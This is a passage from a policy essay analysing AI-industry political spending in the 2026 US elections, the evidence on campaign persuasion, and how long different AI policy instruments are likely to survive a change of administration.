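Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul. A super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help elect him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Outside spending was therefore nearly even, with about $19.4 million for Bores and $18.2 million against him or for Lasher.

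Lasher won on 23 June with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. The margin was about 5,000 votes, according to The Information.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but some observers think the network's spending against him nearly won him the seat. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. A New York Democratic strategist told Nguyen that Bores had not been well known before the AI companies targeted him.

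Attacks can make an obscure candidate famous, but Calvin's evidence does not separate the effect of the backlash from other possible causes of Bores's rise. Candidates often start in single digits and rise as voters begin to pay attention, and Bores also had $19.4 million of outside help. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, was more careful and found it unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.

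The networks spent more than $20 million on the race, but it had less effect on AI policy than that sum suggests. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on data centres, so he and Bores would probably vote the same way on most AI bills. Public First's co-founder, Brad Carson, told Brown and colleagues before the vote, "We win either way." *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher promised in his victory speech to take no cues from either company. Bores would have brought to Congress technical knowledge and experience of writing an AI law, which a co-sponsor may not have.

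### What a donation to Bores could buy

Before the primary, one supporter who had given Bores the legal maximum of $3,500 publicly urged others to give too. He had read an essay arguing that such donations were extremely cost-effective. His main arguments were that the race was very close, with prediction markets giving Bores a 41% chance, that Bores was far better on AI than an ordinary politician, and that if Bores lost, other politicians would learn that supporting AI regulation could end their careers.

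We can estimate what such a donation bought. A lead of about four points and 5,000 votes implies that roughly 122,000 people voted, about 43,000 of them for Bores. Even if the $19.4 million had produced every one of his votes, each would have cost about $450. The real cost per vote must be higher, since he would have won some votes without the money. Suppose it was $1,000.

Suppose also that a sensible forecast of the margin before the vote was centered on the value implied by the market odds, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, or about 12,000 votes. Each vote added to Bores's margin then raised his chance of winning by about 1 in 31,000. A $3,500 donation bought 3.5 votes and raised his chance by about 1 in 9,000. Raising it by one percentage point would have cost about $310,000.

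At that price, donating made sense only if electing Bores instead of the likely alternative was worth more than spending about $31 million on the donor's next best option. That is conceivable if the alternative would have fought every AI law, but much harder to believe if the alternative had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Donations to Bores's own campaign may have bought somewhat more per dollar, because broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest advertising rates shortly before an election and can charge super PACs more.

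The result supports the claim that the race was close, but it doesn't justify treating Bores's opponents as typical politicians. There is also little sign in other politicians' later actions that they learned the lesson people feared they would.

The appeal also recommended contacting friends in the district, and quoted a volunteer who thought that 90 minutes of messages had gained about 17 votes. If that was right, about 300 people doing the same would have closed the gap. But the figure was the volunteer's own guess, and some of those friends would have voted for Bores anyway. Messaging friends is still cheap compared with $1,000 a vote, though donors with no friends in Manhattan could not do it.

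### Races where the money may have mattered

The race that AI money is most likely to have decided is another Democratic primary, in March 2026, between Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. Public First's Democratic arm spent $1.62 million on Foushee, and the day after the vote she led by little more than 1,000 votes, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). At $1,000 a vote, the money would have gained her about 1,600 votes, more than her lead. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI and has promised to demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI. Her victory kept a well-placed ally in Congress, though Allam might have supported strict AI rules too.

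Public First also helped two state legislators who had written AI bills reach the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving. San Francisco was bound to elect a Democrat, so the $3 million spent supporting him could affect only which Democrat won. Manny Rutinel, who wrote an AI bill in Colorado, won a swing district there after making his record on AI central to his campaign, Miller and colleagues report. AI super PACs had spent only about $1 million supporting him by the week before his primary. The money could have helped him win the nomination, but in November he also benefited from a national Democratic wave.

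These two may matter more than two ordinary members because they can draft bills and explain them to colleagues. A donor who wants AI laws can reasonably prefer someone who has already written one to a member who only promises to support them.

The largest failure was in South Carolina. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, who lost with 46.5% of the vote. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran on online child safety and phone-free schools. According to McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, Andrews also cast Graham as the face of the data-centre build-out.

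We can't tell from Graham's defeat whether AI money helped her, hurt her or made no difference. The committees came to her aid in the last weeks because she was already in trouble, so the spending was partly a result of her weakness. Her loss also came in a year when Republicans lost Senate seats in Texas and Kansas. Carson therefore went too far in concluding from it that being "pro-data center can't help you".

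Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that opposes the AI industry's influence, spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. Both are Democrats, so the national swing against Republicans can't explain her win, although dissatisfaction with sitting politicians might.

### Persuasion experiments, and the retreat from general elections

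Public First and Leading the Future largely stayed out of contested general elections. Public First spent nothing on the general election until a few days before 26 October. Only 31% of Leading the Future's $7.4 million went to competitive races, mainly because of Graham. Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

Leading the Future says it focused on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy. Sledge reported that the industry cut back once it saw how the public felt about data centres and AI. Both explanations are plausible, and a group that wants allies in both parties also has reason to avoid races where it must help one party take a seat from the other. Leading the Future's explanation is convenient for a network whose cause had become unpopular, but academic research gives it some support.

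In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, campaigns send mail or canvassers to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later ask those voters and a comparison group whom they support. The average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed minds, but the change faded.

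Television advertising seems to work similarly. In early 2006, Texas Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomize when and how heavily it advertised in 18 media markets. Alan Gerber and colleagues reported in 2011 that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by roughly five percentage points, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 survey experiments with about 34,000 people, mostly on advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. Seeing one advertisement changed vote choice by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

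Kalla and Broockman found signs of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures. Voters in a general election usually follow their party, whereas primary voters may know nothing about the candidates except what they read in campaign mail. Primaries also have fewer voters. If another 2% of voters in New York's 12th district had switched from Lasher to Bores, that would have closed almost all of the gap, but an effect that small would rarely decide a Senate race.

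Getting supporters to vote can also matter more when turnout is low. Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven to receive visits, calls, mail or nothing before the 1998 election. A visit raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached, and each mailing raised it by about half a point. Phone calls did not raise it. A campaign that knows which voters care about AI could therefore gain more from sending volunteers to visit them than from another week of television ads.

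None of these experiments tested messages about AI from AI companies' super PACs, and the 12th district primary was atypical because heavy press coverage gave voters plenty of other information. The networks could run a better test. Detecting a two-point effect on vote choice would take about 10,000 survey responses from voters who received the advertising and another 10,000 from voters who didn't. Even at $50 a response, this would cost $1 million, less than a tenth of what the Public First network spent on Bores.

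### Did the spending silence candidates or win their votes?

Bores warned that the campaign against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly trying to send signals. Leading the Future warned politicians that it would target them if they regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First promised to protect them if they did.

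There is little sign that the warning worked in 2026. Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda as the man he had beaten. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won in June. In November, dozens of Democrats won after running against technology companies. But these politicians all spoke up, and a legislator who quietly dropped an AI bill to avoid an $8 million campaign would not appear in these reports. Comparing the number of AI bills that state legislators introduce in 2027 with the number in earlier years would be a better measure of the warning's effect.

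The networks' own advertising did little to make candidates discuss AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that AI-linked committees such as Jobs and Democracy PAC spent over $2.8 million on at least seven congressional candidates in Texas and ran advertisements that didn't mention AI. Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as the economy and immigration instead of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Public First told Transformer that two of its candidates with almost no public record on AI had expressed "strong views" privately, but candidates can break private assurances with very little consequence.

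No one knows whether the money will change votes in Congress. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary, seven weeks before he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes a preemption clause. But it chose him because he already led on AI legislation, so his bill is not evidence that the group's support changed his mind. The same is true of Public First's support for Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on nuclear risks from AI.

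Studies disagree on whether campaign contributions change legislators' votes. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that, in three cases out of four, contributions had no significant effect on votes or appeared to move them in the opposite direction from what donors wanted. Thomas Stratmann did find an effect when he followed the same House members across two votes on banking law in the 1990s. An extra $10,000 from banking interests raised the chance of a vote in the banks' favour by about eight percentage points. That fits Culpepper's finding about quiet politics, since few voters follow banking law.

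### Plans for 2028

Leading the Future says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates the AI industry backs. Carson expects AI safety to be a litmus test in 2028 that forces politicians of both parties to take a critical position on technology. In June he promised that officials who back AI safeguards would never stand alone.

Advocates should discount announcements of planned campaign spending. Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million in 2026, but only $54 million is documented. Carson told CNBC that Public First would spend in 50 to 60 races, but it backed 17 congressional candidates. Innovation Council Action, the group allied with Trump, promised $100 million, but Transformer found no record of any spending.

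A presidential race would also involve far more money than the networks have. Kamala Harris's campaign alone raised over $1 billion in 2024, and by the autumn of 2028 voters will have heard a lot about both nominees. Donors who want to influence AI policy through elections would probably have more effect in open congressional primaries in 2028, provided the leading candidates disagree about AI. They could check for disagreement before spending money by asking each candidate which AI bills they would vote for.

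## Which policies survive a change of government

A new president could cancel much of what advocates win from the Trump administration. If that happens, work with incumbents would affect only decisions made before 20 January 2029. If most of the gains last, the same work also influences the next term, and it matters less who wins in 2028.

If the critical decisions have a 30% chance of falling before January 2029 and no policy from Trump's term survives the handover, an hour spent on incumbents has to be 2.3 times as effective as an hour spent on their successors to be equally worthwhile. If each policy has a probability s of surviving, the threshold is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7s), which falls to about 1.1 if half the policies survive and to 0.7 if all do.

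The table lists the main instruments and what it takes to undo each one. International agreements come last because their durability depends mostly on their terms.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | The same day |
| Executive order | The president | The same day |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress if the rule is recent | Often a year or more, but days for some export rules |
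| Office set up by a department | The department's head | Days or weeks |
| Federal statute | Congress with the president's signature or over a veto, or the courts | Months to decades |
| State law | The state's legislature, Congress through preemption, or the courts | Months to decades |
| International agreement | In practice, the president | After any notice period, often six months to a year |

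### Pledges and executive orders

A company can abandon a pledge without waiting for an election, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause unsafe development. The White House Accord is just as easy to ignore because no law backs it. State law can make some pledges harder to drop. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain any important change within 30 days.

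Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The clearest loss was the requirement that certain developers report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make these reports quarterly, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

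Some of Biden's AI policies survived in altered form. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced his guidance on how federal agencies use AI, but it still required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and manage the risks of high-impact uses.

Most executive orders last longer than Biden's order on AI did. Presidents issued nearly 6,500 orders between 1937 and January 2021, and about three quarters have never been formally revoked. An order had roughly an 11% chance of being revoked in the next full presidential term, and a change of party added about 4.5 percentage points. These averages overstate how long AI orders are likely to last, because they include many orders that no successor cared about, whereas Trump had campaigned against Biden's. Officials can also stop enforcing an order that hasn't been revoked.

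The circumstances in which a president signs an order also affect how long it lasts. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis on orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 to estimate how long orders last and what makes them end sooner. Orders issued under divided government were more likely to persist, perhaps because presidents moderated them to avoid provoking Congress. Trump's orders of 2027 and 2028 will fall into this group, but in the longer record, unified government raised the chance of revocation in the next term by only about three percentage points.

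### When revocation changes little

A successor who revokes a policy may be unable to undo its results. In 2015, Barack Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers that the military had passed on to police forces. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the government had already scrapped much of the equipment, and the National Guard in Michigan had blown up old vehicles in target practice. The number of military weapons held by police did not generally rise afterwards.

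This pattern also appears in the wider record, where later presidents revoked 21% of orders that moved, gave away or committed government property or staff, compared with 30% of other orders. In AI, a president who takes office in 2029 could ban sales of Nvidia's H200 to China on the first day, but could not retrieve the chips already there. The president also could not take back information that officials have declassified.

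Policies can also last because they strengthen the people who want to keep them. Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* gives the example of the Obama administration's decision not to enforce federal drug law against cannabis markets that states had legalised. Trump's attorney general formally rescinded that policy in January 2018, but two years later there was no clear sign that enforcement had resumed. By then, state cannabis industries had grown and gained political influence. A ban on foreign aid to groups that provide or promote abortion did not strengthen its supporters in this way, and presidents have dropped or restored it with each change of party since the 1990s.

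Foster offers another reason why executive orders seem fragile. Groups that are strong enough get their policy from Congress, while weaker groups settle for an order and are then too weak to defend it. Biden's order fits this account fairly well, because its reporting duty imposed costs on a few companies and created no industry that depended on it. An order that required independent audits might last longer, because auditing firms would lobby to keep their customers. But this prediction rests on a formal model and one main case, and AI developers would probably still have more money than their auditors.

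### Rules and the agencies that apply them

To issue a rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft, take public comments and explain its final decision, and it must do all of this again to repeal the rule. If Commerce had finished its reporting rule in 2024, revoking Biden's order would not have automatically repealed the rule.

Export rules are exempt from most of this procedure, so an administration can make or remove them quickly. Biden's Commerce Department published a worldwide system of limits on AI chip exports on 15 January 2025, and companies were to comply from 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the system and told officials not to enforce it.

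Rules issued late in a president's term carry a further risk. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules from roughly the last months of the previous administration by simple majorities, if the president agrees. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. In 2017, Congress and Trump cancelled more than a dozen of Obama's rules this way. An AI safety rule finished in October 2028 could therefore be worse than no rule, because cancelling it would also stop a later administration from reviving it.

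The US AI Safety Institute outlived the executive order that led to its creation. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST, which Congress created and continued to fund, but no statute protected the institute itself. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The next month, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. In June, Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on national security risks and foreign AI.

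The institute kept testing models after the change of government. Before it, the institute and its British counterpart had together tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Afterwards, the renamed centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models dated from August 2024, and both companies said in September 2025 that they were still working with the centre. By May 2026, it was signing voluntary agreements with developers to test for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The centre must have kept at least some of its technical expertise to do this, even though its leadership and stated purpose had changed.

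This was a good result for people who mainly fear catastrophic misuse of AI, because the tests that matter most to them continued. People concerned about discrimination lost more. Advocates who want an office to survive should probably give it work that both parties value and place it in an older agency with its own budget.

*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a June 2026 draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would write existing AI programmes into law. A commerce secretary could then not close the centre without Congress, but could still appoint a hostile director, and Congress could still cut the centre's funding.

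### How often Congress undoes its own work

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Congress cut, altered or ended them very often, and more so after control of Congress switched parties, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes also ended at an unusually high rate in 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office and Republicans gained the Senate. The study is more relevant to the AI centre's budget than to a safety duty on companies, because the duty needs much less federal money.

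Laws passed by strong, unified coalitions last longer without amendment than those passed by diverse ones, according to Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008). They looked at political conditions when Congress passed each law, especially divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. In a later project, summarised on the grants website Grantome, they found that less complex and less divisive laws also lasted longer. Amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so early amendment is not always a failure.

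By these measures, an AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 would have mixed prospects of lasting. A Democratic Congress would pass it and a Republican president would sign it, which suggests early amendment, although the two chambers would probably be fairly close politically, which suggests the opposite. Advocates who win Republican votes by making the text longer and vaguer could lose some of the durability they gain from making it less divisive.

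LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes a survival model based on major repeals from 1877 to 2012. In the model, outright repeal was most likely under a majority that was ideologically united and had spent a long time out of power. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a one-standard-deviation increase in their unity would have raised the probability of repeal by 208% in relative terms, turning a 1% chance into about 3%.

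The model measures time out of power by counting the chambers a party failed to control in each Congress over the previous ten years. If Republicans took both chambers in January 2029, their count would be six out of ten, compared with nine in 1995, so the extra pressure for repeal would probably be smaller. They would also need 60 Senate votes to repeal most AI laws, unless they abolished that requirement.

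Parts of a law can disappear even if the law itself survives. Scheffler (2024) points out that Congress or the courts removed or weakened several of the most important provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, some before they took effect. He links this to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo. For example, Congress set a tax on expensive health plans to begin in 2018, postponed it twice, and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it.

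If an AI bill's audits began in 2029, companies could spend the 2028 campaign asking both nominees to cancel them. A delayed start is still a tempting concession for lawmakers, because companies want time to prepare.

### State laws and preemption

State laws give advocates some protection against a change of president. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so both should apply through the 2028 election and after the next inauguration. The National Law Review expects laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois to keep setting the baseline for companies.

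In the October 2028 case, SB 53 could apply even if the company never released its system. The largest developers have to send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. That might be too slow for a system that is already helping to build its successor. California can fine a company that fails to report, but SB 53 doesn't let the state order the company to stop work on the system.

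Congress could preempt these protections. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers the main subjects of such laws but would leave in place general laws and state rules on minors, government purchasing, and the companies and people who use AI. Trahan's revision spares stronger state laws, so someone would have to decide whether a state law was stronger, and a company could dispute that in court for much of the critical period.

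The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, the preemption would have lasted until December 2029, covering the rest of Trump's term and most of his successor's first year. A lawmaker who expects a long debate about AI would see this as a temporary pause, but for anyone who expects the critical decisions by the end of 2029, it would have much the same effect as permanent preemption.

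The Democratic victory makes preemption less likely before 2029. Even with Republican majorities, supporters failed to pass the moratorium and then failed to attach preemption to the defence law for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026). Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued that preemption gets harder as states pass more laws and those laws vary more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). But differences between state laws give companies a stronger reason to ask for a single national rule.

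A president can pressure states without preempting their laws. Trump's order of December 2025 also asked agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants from states whose AI laws conflict with his policy (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act was preempted wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

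Colorado had already replaced its 2024 AI act in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group said the new version lost many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause of the change, since Governor Jared Polis had criticised the original law when he signed it. Still, if a Democratic president revoked Trump's order in 2029, that would not by itself restore the requirements Colorado dropped.

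Ballot measures are especially durable. Among more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected since 1900, those approved were over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or 100 years later. Because the votes were close, the approved and rejected policies were probably similar in other ways, so this is strong evidence that winning the vote caused much of the difference. But a California measure on the November 2028 ballot could not take effect until December, which would be too late for the October 2028 case. Federal law could still preempt it.

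### What happened with the Paris Agreement

Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without asking the Senate for its consent, and it took effect on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump first won the presidency. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement barred members from giving notice of withdrawal for three years and then required another year's wait, so the United States did not leave until 4 November 2020. Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and membership resumed on 19 February 2021. Trump ordered a second exit on 20 January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after formal notice.

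The United States was outside the Paris climate agreement for only 107 days between November 2016 and January 2026, even though Donald Trump, who opposed it, was president for about half of that time. But membership did not preserve the policy, because Trump stopped carrying out the agreement as soon as he announced his first withdrawal. Notice periods give other countries some warning and make it easier for a successor to rejoin, but they cannot make a president comply.

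Senate approval gives a treaty only limited protection against a later president. The Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1988, and Trump withdrew from it in August 2019 after six months' notice.

The comparison with AI is weak. Climate damage depends on emissions over decades, so a later president can partly make up for four lost years. A country that uses those years to build superintelligence might leave its rivals no chance to catch up. Almost every other country stayed in the Paris Agreement, while an AI agreement between the United States and China would probably collapse if either left. AI could also advance a long way during a year's notice of withdrawal, since the length of tasks it can complete would grow eightfold if it doubled every four months.

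Inspections and monitoring equipment might last better than promises. If American and Chinese officials had already installed monitoring devices in each other's data centres, a new president who wanted to leave the agreement would have to remove them openly and lose the information they provided. The president could still leave, but would see more clearly what would be lost.

### Speed against durability

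Under short timelines, a policy only has to last through the critical period. An order signed in 2027 and revoked in January 2029 could do more good than a permanent law that takes effect later, if the decisions the order affects come in 2028.

Suppose Trump could sign an order in early 2027 that had a 30% chance of surviving after he left. Advocates could instead spend their effort on an equally strong law that would take effect in January 2029 and cover 90% of the critical decisions made after that. The table uses the three hypothetical forecasters who expected transformative AI early, in the middle or late, and applies both corrections for when decisions fall. The last column gives the chance of passage at which the law would be as valuable as the order.

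| Forecaster | Critical decisions the order covers | Critical decisions the law covers if it passes | Chance of passage the law needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Middle | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Late | 34% | 85% | 40% |

Advocates who expect AI early should take the order unless the law is certain to pass, while those who expect it late could reasonably work for a law with an even chance of passing. These thresholds also depend on how likely the order is to survive a change of government. If that chance is 50%, the order would be better than even a certain law for those who expect AI early. For the law to be the better choice, it would need a 94% chance of passing in the middle case and 63% in the late one.

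The comparison favours the order by assuming the two are equally strong, when only a law could create a regulator with power to punish companies. Advocates can also seek both, unless the order makes the law harder to pass, as some of them think Biden's did. Congress could reduce the conflict by having the most urgent parts of a law take effect at once. For example, a power to suspend a dangerous model could start the day the president signs the law, and the audits could start a year later.

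Biden's order shows the risk of relying on speed. It gave the government information about powerful models for about a year, but no emergency occurred in that time of the kind where the information would have been most useful.

### The value of being able to undo a mistake

Reversibility also lets a successor remove a harmful rule. Advocates who dislike Trump's executive order against state AI laws benefit because the next president can revoke it without Congress. If Congress wrote an emergency power into a statute and a president misused it against companies, that president could veto a repeal.

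Suppose an advocate is 60% sure that a rule will help. Assume also that the rule would do as much harm if the advocate is wrong as good if the advocate is right. If the rule is reversible, the next president can keep it or drop it. After the handover, a reversible rule is expected to do twice as much good as a permanent one if the president judges correctly 80% of the time, but only half as much if the president is right half the time. Under these assumptions, reversibility helps whenever the president is more likely than the advocate to judge the rule correctly.

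By 2029, a new president should have better evidence about AI than anyone has now. But Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, which left little time for a new review of how its parts were working. A successor who acts for partisan reasons will remove good rules along with bad ones.

Congress could add an expiry date to a law instead of relying on the next president's judgement. If an emergency power lasted until January 2031, it would cover the handover and give the new administration two years to learn how to use it. But 41 senators could then end the power by blocking its renewal.
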